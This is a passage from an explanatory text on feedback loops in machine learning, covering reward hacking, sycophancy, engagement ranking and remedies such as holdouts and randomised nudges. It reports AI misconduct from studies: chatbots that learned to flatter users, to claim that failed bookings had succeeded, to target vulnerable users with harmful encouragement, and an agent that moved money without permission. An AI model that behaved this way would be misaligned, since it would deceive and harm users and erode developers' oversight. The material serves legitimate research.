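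Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and retrain before each one, the final gold score is β × d × log k higher than with a single reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again for illustration, the gold score under a single reward model peaks at 1.8 at a distance of 4.5 and falls back to zero at 12.2. If the same distance of 12.2 is split into four stages, each covers only about 3, stops short of the peak and adds 1.7, for a total of 6.8.

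That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the last stage is as productive as the first and that the judges notice the faults. If the judges also prefer needlessly long answers, new comparisons will confirm the error. If the answers change what the judges value, as flattery might, retraining can increase the error.

A fixed measure can also fail because it models a real feedback loop inaccurately. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already seen. They compared 100,000 versions of the recommender, which differed in how much they adjusted their suggestions after each response. The test used to choose among them underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape users' tastes. Test scores correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8, but the version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction score of only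 986. The best version would have had a true score of 56,539.

Much of that gap comes from the scoring formula. A perfect recommendation earns 100,000 points and one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100, so a few near-perfect matches make up most of the total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider the simulation compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it does show how the wrong system can score higher in a test on simulated users when the test incorrectly models how that system will change them.

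## Optimising the approval of people the system influences

The users in that simulation came to like whatever the recommender showed them, so the recommender could raise its score by changing their preferences as well as by satisfying them. This can happen whenever the score is a person's reaction, such as a click, a rating or a return visit. A person's next rating depends partly on what the system has already said to them, whereas a fixed program gives the same essay the same mark every time.

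Suppose a travel company trains a booking assistant on its customers' ratings, and 70 of 100 customers approve of it. The assistant can raise that figure in three ways:

- **Serve people better.** The assistant learns to check passport details before it pays. Ten more bookings succeed, and approval rises to 80%.
- **Keep the people who are easy to please.** Of the 100 customers, 60 are easy-going and 54 of them approve, while 40 are exacting and 16 of them approve. If 30 typical exacting customers give up on the assistant, 58 of the remaining 70 approve. Approval rises to 83%, although nobody has had better service.
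- **Change what people want.** In an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the booking tool failed, and the trained model learned to ask customers whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A customer who drops the trip has no failed booking to complain about.

The company sees only that ratings have gone up. To tell the three apart, it would have to know who left and what the customers wanted before they talked to the assistant.

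### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The best-known case began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release the next day. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

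OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 30% it still leads, by 0.1. At 40% the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

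The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch check for it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, and a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass it.

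OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the A/B results are good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account reports the effect of removing only the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

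### How preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They use the previous section's formula for training with a KL penalty of strength λ. In the simplest case, the reward model scores every agreeing answer Δ points above every answer that corrects the user. Then

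new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(Δ/λ)

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, Δ is half a point and λ is 0.5. Training raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model then agrees 40% of the time. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.7%. Training on a biased reward therefore does the most harm where the model's answers were mixed before training.

When scores vary, a few high ones can decide the outcome, so a developer who compares only the averages can predict the wrong result. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while one in ten agreeing answers scores 2 and the rest score 0. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.2. With a strong penalty (λ = 2), agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.5), it rises to 37%, because training makes the rare agreeing answers that score 2 much more likely.

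The bias in the reward model comes from the people who compared the answers. If the reward model can fit their choices exactly, it scores agreeing answers higher than corrections on average exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing agreement over correction are positive. This can fail even when most choices are for agreement. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly below zero, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

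Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the misconception. They have not tested this. If they are right, ratings from a chatbot's own users are a worse training signal than ratings from paid raters who did not ask the questions.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken suggestion or objection. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Correcting answers scored higher on average for most questions, but agreeing answers did so for roughly 30–40%, which is too many to ignore. On the questions where agreeing answers scored higher, choosing the highest-scoring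 of several answers made a model more sycophantic. On the rest, it made the model less so.

The smallest correction that stops agreement from rising is a penalty on agreeing answers to such questions. In the first example above, this penalty equals the half point those answers had gained. To apply it, a developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement, because a model trained against an unreliable detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

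### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Simple tests now find little sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rates of 0% in 22 of 24 results on recent models and attributes this to tests that have become too easy. Tests that use longer conversations find more sycophancy.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user presses for a particular answer over five messages. In one, an employee anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. Another language model judged whether the assistant gave in or flattered the user without good reason. In separate scenarios, it judged whether the assistant was cold, meaning it ignored or distorted what the user had shared about their feelings and circumstances, or overrode their choices.

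Eight widely used models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios, and about a third of these failures were severe. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position when the user insisted without offering new evidence. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, which helps explain why single-question tests miss them.

Instructions made a large difference:

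| Instructions to the model | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | under 2% | 8.2% | under 1% |

These percentages don't estimate how often the models flatter people in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. They also tuned the last set of instructions using their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

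Sycophancy shows no clear trend over time. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini family of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to discouraging or moralising replies.

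### Whether people prefer flattering answers

If people reliably prefer flattery, companies that compete for users will be under pressure to supply it. Experiments published in 2026 only partly support this.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the agreeing one.

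Flattery can also affect how people treat each other. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who gave 11 models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model left participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, 50% apologised or admitted fault, instead of 75%. Participants still trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

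Conlon and Schwardmann point out that an earlier version of this work compared a sycophantic model with one told to be the opposite, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more willing to apologise if they had talked to no AI. Their own experiment included that comparison. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision.

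The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that people would end up further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this convergence but didn't leave people further apart than those who had no conversation.

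A likely explanation is that people discount flattery they expect. If a friend praises everything you cook, you learn to listen for the dish that gets slightly less praise. The friend's praise remains useful until it becomes more flattering than you are used to.

Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.10). This conflicts less with Hall and Hart's finding than it seems to, because people may prefer agreement to a challenge and still not want more agreement than current chatbots already provide. The two studies also involved different decisions. A person dividing money between investments has reason to want the right answer, whereas someone who has just quarrelled with a partner may mostly want support.

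### Training on users' reactions alone

User ratings were one of several signals in the GPT-4o update. Williams and colleagues used user ratings as the only reward and trained for many rounds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers. Training then made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated chatbot.

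The conversations covered four kinds of use, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them, often within a few rounds:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | No mention of an error | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
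| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In a further test of the therapy setting, most users gave low ratings to harmful encouragement, and only a few "gameable" users rewarded it. Even when gameable users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else properly. This earns the highest score, because encouraging everyone would displease the other 98% and encouraging nobody would lose the high ratings from the 2%. The chatbot identified gameable users from background details in the conversation, such as signs that a user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

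A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves, so training on their feedback can teach the chatbot different tricks for different kinds of people.

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Those tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original's.

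Filtering worked better, but not reliably. A second language model read each conversation and removed those it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of the trip instead, which the filter often failed to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

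No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, because taking the risk always turned out well for the user. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, which is a fair reply to the objection that most people would not. It is still unclear whether a real chatbot could identify such a minority from less obvious clues, and whether a company would use ratings with so little else to balance them.

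### Chasing approval without retraining

A deployed model can also adjust to people's reactions while its parameters stay the same (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*). Suppose a company asks a model to write posts that attract attention. The model writes one, and the company's software records the response and adds the post and its results to the next prompt. The model then writes a version that is likely to do better. Because the feedback reaches the model through its prompt, the loop can repeat many times a day.

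In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, a model's repeated rewriting made posts more engaging and more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxicity. They call this output refinement. They also studied a second process, policy refinement, in which the model changes its plan after meeting an obstacle. For example, a model that finds too little money in an account to pay a bill may move money from another account without permission.

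They call both "in-context reward hacking" because the model pursues a goal during use and causes harm that its instructions did not call for. A test that asks for a single post would miss changes that appear by the tenth draft. The experiment used language models as the audience, so it shows that the feedback loop can occur but not how quickly it would develop with real readers.

### What engagement ranking amplifies

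Many social media platforms rank posts by engagement, the predicted chance that a user will like, share, reply to or linger over each one. This ranking relies on revealed preferences, the wants that people's behaviour implies, rather than stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of 806 American users of Twitter, now X. The study compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of them in random order, without being told which were which.

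| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

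Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site when it ranks tweets by engagement. Yet users valued the tweets this ranking chose only slightly more than the newest ones, and they valued the political tweets it chose less. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

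Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil tweets from the other side that readers would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the new ranking greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

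The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and lasting effects are less certain. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how users felt about the other side. Those experiments could not detect a slower loop in which writers learn what the algorithm rewards and everyone's feed becomes angrier, even for people who see only the newest posts.

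In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gap between stated and revealed preferences. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Posts the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with the users' values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

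Likes and reposts matched people's stated values. Replies matched them much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a post that 2% of viewers reply to counts as much as one that 54% like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too, which strengthens the pattern.

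That would be positive feedback, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it causally. Their evidence on personal behaviour is also limited. The 961 engagements they could analyse came from 149 people. Replies were 6.8% of engagements, so the figures for them may be based on only about 65 replies.

### Which preferences should count

Supporters of revealed behaviour can point out that people give up something when they spend attention on a post, but not when they answer a survey. People may tell a researcher that they want serious news because they would like to be the kind of person who does. Platforms also have behavioural data for every user, but rarely know what users would say about a given post. And a company that overrides people's choices has to decide for them what is good. Stated preferences also have faults, as the re-ranked tweets showed.

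The strongest objection is that people can react to something without wanting more of it, as when they answer an insult. This objection applies to some kinds of behaviour more than others. In Epstein and colleagues' data, likes and reposts were fairly good evidence of people's values, so a platform could keep using behaviour but give replies less weight. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants said which chatbot they wanted next, a choice with possible consequences, they did not favour the more flattering one.

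Neither side of this argument has an easy answer when the system has changed people's preferences. Suppose a traveller values a trip at 8 and staying at home at 3. A booking assistant that cannot complete the booking criticises the trip, and the traveller now values it at 4 and staying at home at 5. Staying at home is 5 points worse than the trip by the original preferences, but 1 point better by the new ones. The assistant would get credit whether it was judged by what the traveller says or by what the traveller does.

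A system judged only by people's original preferences could never help them acquire a taste. Someone who values opera at 2 and pop music at 6 might follow a gradual series of recommendations and end up valuing opera at 8, yet by their original preferences every evening at the opera is a mistake. Judging the system by the new preferences instead would reward it for creating whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight more heavily, is a good guide when people come to regret what they once approved of, but it does not help when the change in their preferences lasts.

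A more promising test is whether people would accept the way their preferences changed if they knew about it. The traveller would object on learning that a failed booking had prompted the remarks about the weather, whereas the opera listener has nothing similar to discover. Pulipaka and colleagues apply a related standard to models, which should change their position in response to evidence but not to mere insistence. The same standard could apply to models' influence on people. But somebody still has to decide what the person ought to know, and a persuasive enough system might also win approval for its methods. Williams and colleagues review the proposals made so far and doubt that any can rule out harmful influence without unrealistic assumptions.

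## Detecting a harmful loop and testing a remedy

A company can weigh its users' old preferences against their new ones only if it knows its system changed those preferences, and ordinary tests rarely show this. A standard test compares a model's predictions with recent outcomes, so a harmful loop can improve the score if the model influenced those outcomes. The bank described earlier, for example, correctly predicted a default rate of 10%, but only because its own interest rates caused some of the defaults.

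Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a model may become worse at ranking patients after deployment because it is helping them. If doctors successfully treat the patients the model ranks as most at risk, those patients no longer have the worst outcomes, and the ranking looks wrong.

Testing one model at a time can also miss a loop that runs through several. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls a loop direct when a model influences the selection of its own training data, and hidden when two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one model might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. A change to the review model affects which products people click, which changes the product model's training data. Engineers may also build on another team's predictions,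 read from a log file, without telling that team. The paper gives examples of loops but no measurements. It adds that all loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when a company rarely updates its models.

### Three explanations for the same trend

Suppose the bank predicts more defaults in the east of a city than in the west, and over four years the predicted gap grows from 2 percentage points to 3, 3.5 and 3.75. A feedback loop could produce this series if easterners would default 2 points more often anyway and higher interest rates turned half of each year's predicted gap into real defaults. A factory closure in the east could also produce it if the layoffs came in ever smaller waves. A third possible cause is that the bank wrongly marked some repaid eastern loans as defaults during a computer migration, then added the faulty files to its training data in ever smaller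 batches.

The series fits all three explanations, so the bank needs other observations:

| Cause | Real gap among borrowers whose interest rates ignore the prediction | Predicted gap after the bank corrects its files | Effect of randomly raising some predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory closure | Grows | Stays | None |
| Faulty files | Does not grow | Returns to its old size | None |
| Loop | Stays at 2 points | Stays | More of those borrowers default |

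The causes can also combine. The faulty files might lead the bank to charge easterners more, and some might default as a result. Correcting the files would not undo those real defaults, so the gap would fade only over several rounds of retraining.

### Leaving some people out

The first column of that table requires a holdout, a randomly chosen group whose treatment does not depend on the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, and the aspirin lowers their risk. As with the sepsis warnings described earlier, a model retrained on all patients would therefore underestimate these women's risk without aspirin.

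With a holdout, the hospital picks some women at random before calculating any scores, and doctors treat them according to best practice without a score. The next model learns only from this group. Women who received a score but no aspirin can't replace the holdout, because the doctors' decisions depended partly on the score.

A larger holdout makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without the score. Suppose, for illustration, that each patient in the holdout loses 1 unit of health on average by going without the score, and that everyone else loses 10/n units each because of errors in a score trained on a holdout of n patients. In a population of 100,000, a holdout of 1,000 leads to a total loss of about 2,000 units. Holdouts of 100 and 10,000 both lead to a loss about five times as large.

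Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, total harm need not grow faster than the population to the power of two thirds. In a population eight times as large, total harm would then be about four times as great, whereas a lasting error in the score would do eight times as much harm because it affects everyone. They therefore argue that refusing to use a holdout can be the less ethical choice. This is a strong argument about total harm, but the women in the holdout get no benefit in return for their extra risk. The team tested its method numerically, not by withholding the score from patients.

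The method also assumes that the model does not affect the holdout group indirectly. Doctors who have used a score for years may recognise high-risk patients without it. On a video site, holdout users still receive clips from friends whose feeds the recommender chooses. If they get 30% of its influence this way, comparing them with other users shows only 70% of its effect. Randomising whole towns reduces such contact but leaves far fewer independent groups to compare.

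### Weighting by the chance of a decision

A company can avoid a separate holdout if its system makes decisions partly at random and records the probability of each one. The company then weights each outcome by the inverse of that probability, which is in effect what the urn correction does for police records.

Suppose 1,000 comedy fans and 1,000 other people visit a video site. The site shows a new clip to each fan with 90% probability and to each of the others with 10% probability. Among those who see it, 80% of the fans and 20% of the others like it.

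| | Visitors | Saw the clip | Liked it | Weight | Weighted likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 1,000 | 900 | 720 | 1/0.9 | 800 |
| Others | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 1/0.1 | 200 |

The raw records contain 740 likes from 1,000 viewings, or 74%. The weighted total is 1,000 likes from 2,000 visitors, which gives the correct rate of 50%.

Rare decisions make the estimate noisy. If the site showed the clip to only one in 1,000 of the other visitors, that single viewing would count as 1,000. The estimate for this group would be either 0% or 100%, although the true figure is 20%. If the site never showed them the clip, no weighting could reveal their opinion.

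*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) applies weighting to a recommender that is retrained many times. In its example, two people both like dramas, but one also likes horror and the other science fiction. A recommender that happens to start with dramas gets good ratings from both, keeps recommending dramas and models their tastes as identical. Weighting gives more influence to the occasional unlikely recommendation that would reveal the difference.

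Many sites never recommend the same item to a person twice, so the probability of recommending it again drops to zero. Krauth and colleagues fill the resulting gap in the data with ratings from earlier rounds, assuming that people's responses stay the same over time and do not depend on what others see. In their simulations, the method improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did. But the assumption fails when recommendations change people's tastes. Weighting doesn't correct for that change, because it only adjusts for whose reactions the site recorded.

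Large companies can randomise recommendations on a working system. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports that Netflix did so for five weeks in eight groups of about a million users each, showing each group more of one category, such as films. The changes were about as large as those in the company's routine tests. The experiment measured how recommendations affect viewing, which is half of the feedback loop. The other half is how viewing affects later recommendations.

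Lending at random to improve a bank's data is harder to justify because it can harm borrowers. Under the credit-score assumptions described earlier, a loan to someone with a 30% chance of repaying lowers that person's expected score by 82.5 points.

### Nudging predictions to measure the gain

In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013), Wager, Chamandy and colleagues measure a feedback loop by adding small random changes to a model's predictions. Because the changes are random, they are unrelated to anything else that might affect the next round of predictions. If the next round varies with them, the altered predictions must have influenced it through their effect on the world, which means there is a loop. Researchers can use the method without knowing how the predictions feed back, so it is useful for hidden loops.

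Suppose the video site adds one minute to the predicted watch time of half its clips, chosen at random, and subtracts one minute from the rest. In the next round, the predictions average 9.4 minutes for the first half and 7.8 for the second. Of the original 2-minute difference, 1.6 minutes have come back, so the loop gain is 0.8. In general,

estimated gain = covariance(next prediction, nudge) / variance(nudge)

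The standard error of this estimate is s/(σ√n), where s is the natural spread of the next predictions, σ is the size of the nudges and n is the number of clips. With a spread of 5 minutes, nudges of 1 minute and 10,000 clips, it is 0.05. For an estimated gain of 0.8, one standard error either side gives a range of 0.75 to 0.85, over which the loop multiplies a constant fault by between 4 and 6.7. If the gain is near 1, a standard error of 0.05 may be too large to tell whether the loop settles at all. Comparing clips that had the same prediction in the first round removes some of the natural spread. If the spread fell from 5 minutes to 1, the standard error would fall to 0.01.

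The nudges make the predictions less accurate, and Wager and colleagues give a formula for when measuring and removing the feedback still reduces the overall error. In the example, if squared predictions average 100, ignoring a gain of 0.8 adds a squared error of 64 per prediction, while measuring and removing it adds only 1.25. If the gain is 0.1, ignoring it adds just 1, so the correction would add slightly more error than the loop. Even small nudges can hurt people near a cut-off. If a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, randomly subtracting a percentage point denies treatment to some patients just above that line.

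Wager and colleagues tested the method on records from a classifier that a search engine was using. They added artificial feedback to about 50,000 records, and the method recovered the feedback's general shape, including a jump at the classifier's cut-off. Because the feedback was simulated, the test doesn't show how strong feedback was in the live system.

The estimate also covers only the effect of a prediction on the same item's next prediction. If retraining on promoted clips raises the predictions for all clips equally, the difference between the two halves will not reflect the increase.

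### A remedy that increased late-night viewing

A large experiment shows why remedies need the same scrutiny. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms urging users to go to bed. The platform had 28 celebrities record short sleep reminders. For about a week in spring 2022, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one.

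Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the group chosen for reminders had 14.75% higher late-night use and 2.18% higher total use. Eight weeks after the campaign, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Their explanation is that the recommender had shown some people too few celebrity videos to learn that those people liked them. The reminders produced the missing data, and the next update made the feed more attractive. After the campaign, the recommended mix did shift towards categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos, but use of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not rank, did not change.

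The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign increased viewing, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker because the researchers inferred the model's update from the feeds. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% of its usual level in the following eight weeks, compared with 3.9% for games. People may also see a different mix of videos at 2 a.m. than at noon, so a group that stayed up later for any reason could have had a different feed. The platform could have settled the question by training two copies of the recommender, one with data from the campaign week and one without, and assigning users to them at random.

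### Comparing models trained on different data

The bank could run a similar comparison by keeping its old prediction of 10% at randomly chosen branches and continuing to retrain at the others. Suppose outside changes raise the underlying default rate, before any effect of the predictions, from 6% to 8%, and each predicted percentage point still adds 0.4 points to the actual rate. Defaults then rise from 10% to 12% at the branches that keep the old prediction and settle at 13.3% at those that retrain. Outside changes therefore account for 2 of the 3.3 extra points, and retraining for the other 1.3.

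An old model that is kept in use continues to do the harm it already does. Only a holdout group whose interest rates are set without the predictions would show the underlying 8%. An old model also goes out of date. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites simulations of disruptions such as the COVID-19 pandemic, in which retrained sepsis models did better than unchanged ones. A fairer comparison is with a model retrained equally often and on the same number of records, but with data from the holdout group.

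Such tests can fail when both groups share a model. Suppose a new feature directly adds one minute of viewing per person, and retraining the model on responses from all users would add another four. In a test on 10% of users, retraining adds about 0.4 minutes for everyone, including the control group. The difference between the groups is still one minute, although a full launch would add five. Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds for this reason.

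Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe possible real cases at the gaming platform Roblox. A new thumbnail design had no significant effect in tests before either of its two launches, but the company measured improvements after both. Changes to the ranking formula also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other changes around the launches could have contributed. One explanation they suggest is that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, which would be a feedback loop through people outside the test.

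They recommend training each group's model only on that group's data, but warn that this can be too expensive. A cheaper option is to expand the test in stages up to half of all users and see whether the measured effect grows. This would not work in the example above, because the difference would be one minute at every stage. The company would also have to check whether viewing in the control group was rising, ideally by comparing it with viewing in a region that has its own model.

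### Simulating many rounds

Simulation can be used to study years of retraining without harming anyone. *FairSense* presents a tool that simulates a system under many combinations of design choices and assumptions about people's reactions. It repeats each simulation until the average result is stable, then uses regression to find which settings affect the result most.

| Simulated system | Combinations | Average change in unfairness | Most influential setting | Variation explained |
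|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 768 | Gap in approval rates rose by 3.2 points | Whether the lender maximised profit or followed equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Gap between men and women rose from 0.25% to 2.9% | Type of model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | Unevenness across districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crimes found outside hot spots | 69% |

In the opioid case, patients with high scores get too little pain relief, so they visit more doctors, which raises their scores further. The regression suggests that developers should examine the choice of model before debating the score at which doctors refuse a prescription.

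For loans, the tool rated a lender that maximised profit as fairer in the long run than one that followed equal opportunity. But it measured fairness by the largest increase in the gap since the start, so a gap that grew from 20 points to 21 would count as fairer than one that grew from 2 to 8.

The researchers did not compare the simulations with real systems, and they note that doing so could be unethical. Their results agreed with earlier theoretical work, including the police urn model, but this is weak support because the simulation also assumed that police find far more crime in predicted hot spots than elsewhere.

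A simulation's results can depend heavily on the assumed reaction. In the bank's equation, raising the effect of each predicted point from 0.8 to 0.9 points of default doubles the default rate at which predictions settle, from 30% to 60%. Measuring this gain with random nudges would therefore make a simulation much more informative. Results can also depend on the number of rounds. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated recommenders whose users accepted suggestions at different fixed rates. Each person's choices became less varied over time with every recommender and dataset tested, which a comparison after one round could have missed.

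### When one remedy undermines another

Waiting for complete outcomes removes the bias from missing purchases, but it adds delay. Suppose an advertising platform corrects its estimate every week by 80% of the last error it measured. If complete outcomes arrived at once, an overestimate of 10% would shrink to 2% and then 0.4%. If the platform has to wait two more weeks for them, each correction responds to an error from two updates earlier:

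| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, % | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

The corrections are now too large for the delay, so the swings grow. Smaller corrections would make the estimate stable again, but the platform would respond more slowly to real changes. Refitting the estimate from scratch on complete outcomes would also avoid these swings if bids did not affect purchase rates, though it would still be out of date.

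Inverse weighting similarly reduces bias but adds noise. If a viewer who was unlikely to be shown a clip happens to enjoy it, the large weight on that one response can make the clip look like a hit. A recommender that promotes the highest estimates will favour such lucky results. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. KL penalties keep a model close to an older version, so they also preserve that version's faults.

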